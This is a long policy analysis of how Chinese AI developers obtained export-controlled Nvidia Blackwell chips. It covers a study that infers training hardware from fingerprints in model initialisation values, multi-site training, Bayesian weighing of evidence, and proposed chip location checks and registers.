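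The best-known Chinese example is Kimi K3. The Information's sources said that Moonshot used Blackwells belonging to two Chinese companies, neither of which had enough for the whole run, so it had to connect eight-chip servers across their data centres. This differs from the White House account, which mentions Thailand, but both could be true if Moonshot used different chips for different stages. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the number of chips or the distance between the sites. The distance matters because two data centres in the same city would be far easier to connect than two in different provinces.

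Because developers can train a model across several sites, the largest single site is not a firm limit on the largest run. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus and the VNET campus at Ulanqab, both in Inner Mongolia, together have about 204,000 H100e. With a fast link and compatible chips, they could perform about 6×10²⁶ operations in 100 days, compared with 2.4×10²⁶ for Horinger alone. But they have different owners, and nobody has reported that they work together. A joint run would need one developer to reserve most of both campuses for the same months. That reservation would be a stronger sign of concentration than a fibre link between them, since cloud companies connect their data centres for many ordinary reasons.

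### China's national computing network

In 2022, China's government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a national programme to connect distant data centres and move work from the crowded east to western regions with plentiful electricity. It could be mistaken for a plan to combine the country's chips into one cluster.

Its published purpose is closer to that of an electricity market. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the government wanted to connect data centres so that they could sell surplus computing power, because many local projects had too few customers. It aimed to cut delays between sites to 20 milliseconds by 2028. Such a delay would hardly matter to a training run that exchanges data every 20 seconds, but the target doesn't specify whether the links could carry a terabyte in each exchange.

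The known uses also involve many customers. The scheme that supplies computing from Hami to Chongqing, for example, serves more than a hundred users. kdwalmsley's newsletter post *"Experts" wrong again* describes China selling spare computing power to many buyers and claims that they include foreign technology companies. That claim needs better support, because the newsletter is an enthusiastic commentator's account.

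Pooling the network's chips for one training run would be difficult, because the data centres have different owners and use chips from different makers. The network could still help a government find idle chips and move ordinary work away from a site it wanted for training. The sign of this would be a large data centre that stopped accepting other customers, and the national totals for computing power would not change.

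## What can a finished model reveal about the chips behind it?

An analyst who finds a shipment or a data centre still has to guess which model, if any, the chips trained. An analyst can also start with a finished model and work back to the chips. Will DePue published a study that does this on 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue examined the published parameters of models from Chinese companies and found a pattern matching Blackwell chips in six of them. US officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were using Blackwells, but without publishing technical evidence.

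### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training begins, the developer's software gives every parameter a random-looking starting value, which it calculates from a number called the seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same values. PyTorch, a widely used AI software package, calculates them with a generator called Philox. Philox's designers did not intend it to keep secrets, and Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025) showed in *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* that practical, low-cost attacks work against it.

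An AI chip creates billions of starting values quickly by dividing the work among threads, which are sequences of calculations that run in parallel. Each thread produces its own fixed series of numbers and writes them at regular intervals, so the position of a number depends on how many threads there are. The pattern is easy to see with three or four threads, called A, B, C and D here:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
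|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

Thread A produces the same series in both rows, but its second number is in position 4 in one row and position 5 in the other.

For a large enough set of values, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, according to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, an explainer on the study. The number of cores therefore determines the layout:

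| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training then changes most of the parameters, but some hardly move. A model's vocabulary usually includes a few entries that never occur in the training text, so training has little effect on their parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the parameters for such entries at the start and end of training in three small research models. Their cosine similarity was above 0.999999997, where 1 means that two sets of numbers are identical apart from their overall size. Other parameters keep only a faint statistical link to their starting values, but a large model has billions of them.

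According to the same paper, someone had apparently replaced those three models' original starting values with another model's before training began, and the finished models preserved the replacements. The trace therefore identifies the chip that created the values, which may not be the chip that did the training.

### The search and its checks

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern in each model. Owen explains that the researchers then tested the winning combination, unchanged, on parameters they had kept out of the search.

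With so many attempts, some wrong combination will match well by chance. Unemployment Labs measures the strength of a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds ordinary random variation, and expects the best accidental match to reach about 8. That is slightly cautious, since the expected maximum over 6 trillion independent attempts is about 7.4 for a normal distribution. The best matches for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test reported in the study reaches 20.

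Coincidence is therefore not a serious explanation, but a high sigma can't rule out a different chip that produces the same layout. The study identifies one, AMD's MI300X, which also needs a licence for export to China. It has 304 cores, and an operator can restrict it to 148 or 152. To tell the two makers' chips apart, the researchers looked at rounding, because different chips can round the same calculation slightly differently. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they found 377 values on which Nvidia's and AMD's results differ. The model matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none.

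This test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. That argument is convincing for the 148-core match but slightly less so for the 152-core ones, since 152 is half of 304 and a developer might have a reason to split the chip in two. The researchers also reproduced the patterns of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips.

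The best test of the method used 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer for all 24. In one known case, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra matches the 152-core layout, and its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. Developers usually disclose the chips they trained on, so the result suggests that they normally create the starting values on the same kind of chip. It doesn't rule out errors, because a method with a 12% chance of being wrong about any given model would still get 24 right in a row about 5% of the time. Companies that disclose their hardware may also behave differently from companies with something to hide.

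As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the study. Other researchers can test its claim because the models' parameters are public, whereas they can't test a statement from an unnamed official. Neither Nvidia nor the four companies appear to have responded to the study. Nvidia's "far-fetched" comment was about the earlier report of dismantled servers.

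### Which models match which chips

| Company | Latest earlier model to match Hopper | Models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, B200/B300), V4-Pro (April 2026, GB200/GB300) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026, GB200/GB300), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026, GB200/GB300) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026, B200/B300) |
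| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, GB200/GB300) |

The six models may represent only five large training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and could be the same model with further training.

The newest models that the researchers could read from Alibaba, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. A Blackwell match is stronger evidence that a company has Blackwells than a Hopper match is that it lacks them. A developer who continues training an old model on new chips keeps the old starting values. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, from about six weeks before K3, is built on Hopper-era parameters, with a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Without that part, it would have looked like a pure Hopper model. A company could also hide its Blackwells by creating the starting values on an H800, but it would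 gain nothing by creating them on a forbidden chip and training on a permitted one.

A Hopper match can't show whether a company obtained its chips legally, because the H800, H100 and H200 have the same layout but have been under different export rules.

The study's main findings include no matches to the H20. That chip is also from the Hopper generation, but it has only 78 cores, so a large initialisation would use 159,744 threads and leave a different layout. Chinese companies received more than a million H20s, so the lack of a match fits the view that they bought them mainly for inference. Some developers may still have trained on H20s, because the findings cover mostly recent models, while the best-known claim of H20 training concerns Tencent's older Hunyuan-Large. A developer could also have created the starting values on another chip.

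The researchers found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat-2.0. This is modest support for the company's account of training it on Chinese chips, because a model trained on Nvidia chips would give the same result if its traces were too faint to read.

### How large the runs were

Unemployment Labs estimated the number of chips from each model's active parameters and training tokens. It assumed 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last two columns convert its figures at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell:

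| Model | Blackwells, best estimate | Blackwells, range | H100e, best estimate | H100e, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 2,500–3,800 | 600–11,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 5,000–6,300 | 1,900–15,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 5,000–7,500 | 2,500–20,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 1,300–1,500 | 500–5,000 |
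| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 2,800–4,100 | 1,000–16,000 |

These estimates are much less certain than the chip matches, and Owen notes that the study reports low confidence in them. The trace doesn't record how many chips a developer used or for how long. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, but this is a weak check because DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was itself about 35%. A developer new to Blackwells might achieve lower utilisation and need more chips.

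The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, which reported several thousand Blackwells. With 4,000 of them, DeepSeek could have finished the run in about six weeks. The agreement on chip type is more valuable than the agreement on number, because the model's parameters are evidence independent of both The Information's informants and the US official who later said DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells.

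None of these runs comes close to the scale of a concentrated national effort. On the best estimate, Kimi K3 took about 1.3×10²⁵ operations, four times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training but only about 1% of a 10²⁷-operation run. Even the highest estimate of the chips it used, 20,000 H100e, equals 1% of the stock inside China. All five runs at once would have used 17,000 to 23,000 H100e on the best estimates, also about 1%. Four competing companies had access to Blackwells within about six months of one another, which looks more like a market than an organiser gathering the best chips for one project.

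Unemployment Labs estimates that the largest cluster cost $150–200 million and all five together cost more than half a billion dollars, assuming about $70,000 per chip. It also says the companies have probably spent billions in total on export-controlled chips. The last figure is much more speculative, since a company that rented its Blackwells would have paid for a few months of use rather than for the hardware.

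### Racks or eight-chip servers

The difference between 148 and 152 cores is also a clue to the kind of machine. B200s and B300s usually come in eight-chip servers, while GB200s and GB300s usually come in 72-chip racks. Nvidia also offers smaller GB200 systems, so a GB200 match doesn't prove that the chips were in a rack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 therefore fit the reports that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers, but the other four models do not.

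Moonshot's case is especially puzzling. The trace in Kimi K3 fits the White House's account that the company used GB300s better than it fits the press report of eight-chip servers at two Chinese companies. But the B200/B300 part of Kimi K2.7-Code suggests that Moonshot also had access to eight-chip servers, so it may have created K3's starting values on a rack and done some of the training on those servers.

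Nvidia's advanced racks do reach China. *Nvidia's advanced AI chips found at data center in China* (Chen, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that loan documents from November 2026 place both GB200 and GB300 racks at a data centre in Shanghai. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the GB300 rack, which Bloomberg traced to Gigabyte, for a loan that *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) puts at $14 million. The site has ties to Megaspeed, though Shuoyao calls its relationship with Megaspeed ordinary commercial cooperation. The documents are fairly good evidence that the racks were there, because a lender has a strong interest in checking that its collateral exists.

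The documents do not connect the racks to any of the six models. Kimi K3 would have needed the equivalent of 28 to 42 full racks. Smuggling that many is possible, but renting them abroad is simpler. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, for example, consists of 72-chip racks. Foreign data centres are therefore a somewhat more likely explanation for the four models that match GB200/GB300 than for the two that match eight-chip servers.

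### Location, ownership and law

A model's parameters don't show where the chips were or who owned them, so a Blackwell match doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. *The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China's AI Workarounds* (Wright, 2026) reports that the United States announced its remote-access rule on 16 November. All six models had come out before then, so a company could have lawfully rented Blackwells in Malaysia for one of them. Smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia would have left the same trace.

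The trace doesn't prove that a company had many Blackwells, because a single server can create a model's starting values. To infer a large cluster, we have to assume that the company also trained the model on the same kind of chip, which is reasonable given the 24 known models.

The method also works only after a developer has finished a model and published its parameters. DePue's study came seven months after DeepSeek released V4. Later analyses could be much faster, since the study already covered Kimi K3.1-Pro, which came out the same month as the study. But developers can now take precautions. PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion different seeds, so picking one at random would make a search of 6 trillion combinations almost useless. A developer could also create the starting values on an ordinary processor, or overwrite the unused vocabulary entries before publication. The organisers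 of a secret state run would not need these precautions, because they would have no reason to publish the model.

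## How should the chip evidence be weighed?

Four explanations cover most of what outsiders have seen of China's chip purchases. Companies may need chips for inference, they may be stockpiling ahead of export controls, competing firms may each be training their own models, or someone may be preparing a concentrated training effort. These explanations overlap, because one company can serve users, train models and stockpile in the same month. The comparison below treats each explanation as the main cause of the purchases and gives a rough judgement of how strongly it predicts each observation.

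| Observation | Demand for inference | Buying ahead of controls | Dispersed training by competing firms | Concentrated effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in chip imports | Strongly | Very strongly | Strongly | Strongly |
| Hoarding of high-bandwidth memory | Moderately | Very strongly | Moderately | Strongly |
| Chips passing between firms | Moderately | Moderately | Moderately | Strongly |
| Very large order of network equipment for one site | Weakly | Weakly | Moderately | Very strongly |
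| Sudden fall in chips available to rent | Moderately | Weakly | Moderately | Strongly |

An observation helps an analyst identify a concentrated training effort only if it is more or less likely under that explanation than under the others. An import surge is about equally likely under all of them. Memory chip hoarding is most likely if buyers fear export controls.

Chips and components change hands in China for many ordinary reasons. Samsung's customers passed memory on to Huawei, and Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips that belonged to two other companies. A single transfer is therefore weak evidence of a concentrated training effort. An analyst should look at how many firms gave up chips and whether those chips all went to the same place.

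With network equipment, the size of the order matters most. Several Chinese developers could use a network for 10,000 chips, but a network for 300,000 chips at one site would be far larger than anything yet identified in China. Neither inference nor stockpiling would require one that large.

The rental market could reveal an effort that takes chips from existing users instead of importing new ones. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about a sixth of the national stock from other work, and some of those chips would probably have been for rent. But a popular new model can also use up spare rental capacity within weeks, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done in early 2025. A shortage would be more suspicious if several providers turned customers away at once and no new product explained it.

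### A worked update

Suppose an analyst gives a concentrated effort a 10% chance and divides the other 90% among the ordinary explanations. Imports then surge. Later the analyst learns that several rival firms have given up chips to one site. All the figures are illustrative:

| Main cause | Before | Chance of a surge | After the surge | Chance that several firms give up chips to one site | After both |
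|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for inference | 40% | 70% | 37% | 1% | 7% |
| Buying ahead of controls | 25% | 90% | 29% | 1% | 5% |
| Dispersed training | 25% | 70% | 23% | 2% | 8% |
| Concentrated effort | 10% | 85% | 11% | 40% | 80% |

The calculation is the same as for the refused H200s. For a concentrated effort, 10% times 85% is 8.5%. The products for all four explanations add up to 76.5%, so the new probability is 8.5 divided by 76.5, or 11%.

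The surge therefore raises the probability by about one percentage point. The transfer raises it by almost 70 points, because a transfer is about 32 times as likely under a concentrated effort as under the other explanations combined. Chips are scarce in China and a company that hands them to a competitor loses business, so someone would have to order it to do so or pay it very well. The estimated chance of a transfer under a concentrated effort is only 40% because organisers could instead build a cluster from new Huawei chips.

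The result depends heavily on the 1% and 2% figures. Firms might also give up chips because of a merger, a bankruptcy, or a state-backed cloud company buying surplus machines. If these events made the transfer 5% likely under every ordinary explanation, the final probability would be 50% instead of 80%. False rumours of transfers would have a similar effect, so an analyst should spend more time checking a reported transfer than refining the import figures.

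The update treats the surge and the transfer as separate evidence, which is reasonable only if the chips at the site were already in the country.

American intelligence agencies misread an ambiguous purchase before the Iraq war. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets, because Iraq already used tubes of the same size and alloy for that purpose. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that the specialists had very probably been right. Iraq had tried to hide the purchase, but a rocket programme under sanctions would have done the same.

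### Reports that share a source

Suppose a newspaper report multiplies the odds of a concentrated effort by four, raising its probability from 10% to about 31%. Two more outlets then repeat the story without adding any new information. An analyst who treated all three reports as independent would multiply the odds by four three times and reach 88%.

This kind of repetition is common in the chip evidence. For example, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) and its follow-up a day later, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, relay the same magazine article. That article depends on the word of one congressman, Bill Foster.

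Reports are harder to weigh when their sources partly overlap, as may be the case with The Information's report on DeepSeek's Blackwells and the US official's later statement. How much the official's statement adds depends on how much more likely it was if the story was true than if it was false, given that The Information had already published it. If the official would probably have repeated the story either way, the statement adds little.

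Even independent reports can only establish the event they describe. If customs records, Nvidia's accounts and a distributor all confirm that imports surged, an analyst can be almost certain of the surge. But in the worked example, the probability of a concentrated effort is still only 11% when the surge is certain.

### When nobody finds a cluster

Nobody has publicly identified a Chinese cluster large enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations. How reassuring this is depends on how likely outsiders would be to find one. If they would find it 20% of the time, they would miss it 80% of the time, and they always find nothing when there is nothing to find. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8. Starting from 10%, and ignoring false alarms:

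| Chance of finding an existing cluster | Probability of one after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

If five independent searches, each with a 20% chance of success, all found nothing, the probability of a concentrated training effort would fall to about 3.5%. Five studies of the same satellite images would lower it much less, because they would all miss the same things.

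The chance of detection also depends on how the organisers build the cluster. Satellite images would probably show a new gigawatt campus, so the absence of a suspicious campus is fairly good evidence that nobody is building one, but very weak evidence that nobody is using existing sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because several ordinary sites can work together on one training run.

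Detecting a secret run by tracking chips would require much more precise totals than analysts have now. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips is about 1.3 million H100e wide, four times the 330,000 H100e that the 10²⁷-operation run needs. If smugglers had supplied all 330,000 in addition to Epoch AI's median of 660,000, the true total would be 990,000, still well inside the interval.

An analyst also cannot find a hidden cluster by subtracting the chips in known data centres from the national stock. The Horinger and VNET campuses hold about a tenth of the estimated 2 million H100e in China, and nobody has published a full account of where the rest are. Most are presumably in ordinary company data centres.

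### Who gains from each reading

Many of the people who interpret chip purchases have a stake in the interpretation. Chip sellers benefit if a large order looks like normal business, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that they profit from every chip sold, wherever it ends up. The group is itself campaigning for chip location checks, so it benefits if smuggling seems both serious and easy to fix. So does GeoComply, which sells location technology. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* presents location verification as the solution to smuggling.

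Officials who defend the existing controls would like Huawei's output to look small, while those who want tighter controls benefit when Chinese buying looks alarming. The timing of a disclosure can matter too. A House committee approved a bill on location checks a week after the Supermicro indictment gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

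Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate how many chips they have, as DeepSeek's silence about its total stock suggested. American laboratories have a reason to describe Chinese purchases as threatening, because they can gain from controls that slow their Chinese competitors.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy group, propose a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. Their plan depends on finding and counting the world's AI chips, so they have a reason to be optimistic that this is possible.

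A claim can be true even when the speaker has an interest in making it. An analyst can allow for that interest by asking how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. Nvidia would probably deny large-scale smuggling whether or not it was happening, so its past denials were much weaker evidence than Jensen Huang's later admission.

### Chip location checks

A location check could expose chips that smugglers have declared for Southeast Asia and shipped on to China. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres of fibre away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip can delay its reply but can't make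 it travel faster than the fibre allows. A chip in Inner Mongolia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Singapore, therefore couldn't answer a server in Singapore fast enough to appear to be in neighbouring Johor.

Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake the chip's location, for example by having a computer in Johor answer in its place. They expect reliable checks to need new chips, or a second processor fitted beside existing ones, with better protection against tampering.

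Nvidia already has a simpler tool, its Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, so that BIS can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and other server data. That is less than 2% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025.

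The requirement would probably have applied to Megaspeed. But Nvidia's suspicions there were about boxed servers, and a server without power can't report where it is. If thousands of chips stopped reporting at once, that would be a useful warning, although they might only have been put in storage. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced American chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) said in July that the act was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. In mid-November it was still one of three chip bills being considered for inclusion. The draft allows inspections of facilities, statements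 from companies or location signals from the chips. The quality of the evidence would depend heavily on the method used, since a statement from a smuggler's front company is worth almost nothing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds is better evidence than Foster's account that the basic technology works, at least when the owner cooperates.

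Security is a more serious objection. Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that hidden controls in chips would help hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could endanger the systems that use the chips. A check that only signs a message would be less dangerous than a switch that can turn off a chip, but any new channel needs protection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, and that adding location would require little technical change. This answers the claim that location checks are impractical well, but it doesn't explain how to stop a smuggler from disconnecting the chip.

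The Chinese government treated possible tracking functions in the H20 as a security threat. Compulsory checks would give it another reason to refuse American chips and favour Huawei's. American law cannot make Huawei's chips report their location. ChinaTalk estimates that about half of the computing power inside China already comes from Chinese companies' chips.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, treats location verification as a tool for enforcing export controls. Location verification would be less useful for finding a concentrated effort, because a check accurate to 500 kilometres can show that a chip has left Malaysia but not that it is in a cluster with 300,000 others.

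### Registers of owners and clusters

A register would list who owns AI chips and where the large clusters are. The United States nearly had one for its own territory. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it would not have covered data centres in China anyway.

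Beijing could compile a Chinese register much more easily than Washington could, because it already approves H200 purchases company by company and its officials publish regional totals of computing power. But outsiders would need access to the individual entries and some way to check them. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart say such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, because they need no new technology.

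A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues goes much further. It would ban any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and any training run above 10²⁴ operations. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost six years to reach that training limit. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, at about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded it. Governments would locate existing chips through compulsory reports, supply-chain records, electricity data, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

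If a register were complete, inspectors could also use it to rule out a large run. Data centres would record what their chips did, and inspectors would check whether enough chip-hours were left unexplained for a forbidden run. Two million H100e provide 4.8 billion chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 800 million, so inspectors would have to account for more than five sixths of the hours to exclude one. The check would fail if the register had missed 330,000 chips, because those chips could complete the run in about 100 days. The present uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips is much larger than that.

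### Reports on cloud customers

Licence applications under the November 2026 remote-access rule should give the US government some of what cloud providers know about their Chinese customers.

The licensing threshold of about 760 H100s is low enough to make evasion awkward. A developer that wanted 330,000 H100s without any provider crossing the threshold would have to spread them over more than 430 data centres. If it then linked them for a single training run, the rule would count them together.

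The rule could still miss a customer that hides its Chinese ownership, because it depends on what the exporter knows. BIS need not publish the applications it receives, and the first useful ones may not arrive until early 2027 because existing data centres have a grace period. The details could also change, as BIS is taking public comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. It also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

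The voluntary reporting scheme in the Cloud Security Act would mostly attract reports from companies that were already careful. Employees might be a better source on less careful companies. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, May 2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would have BIS reward people who report illegal exports. An engineer who had seen several companies' servers arrive at one site could then report it, which no customs record or company account would show.
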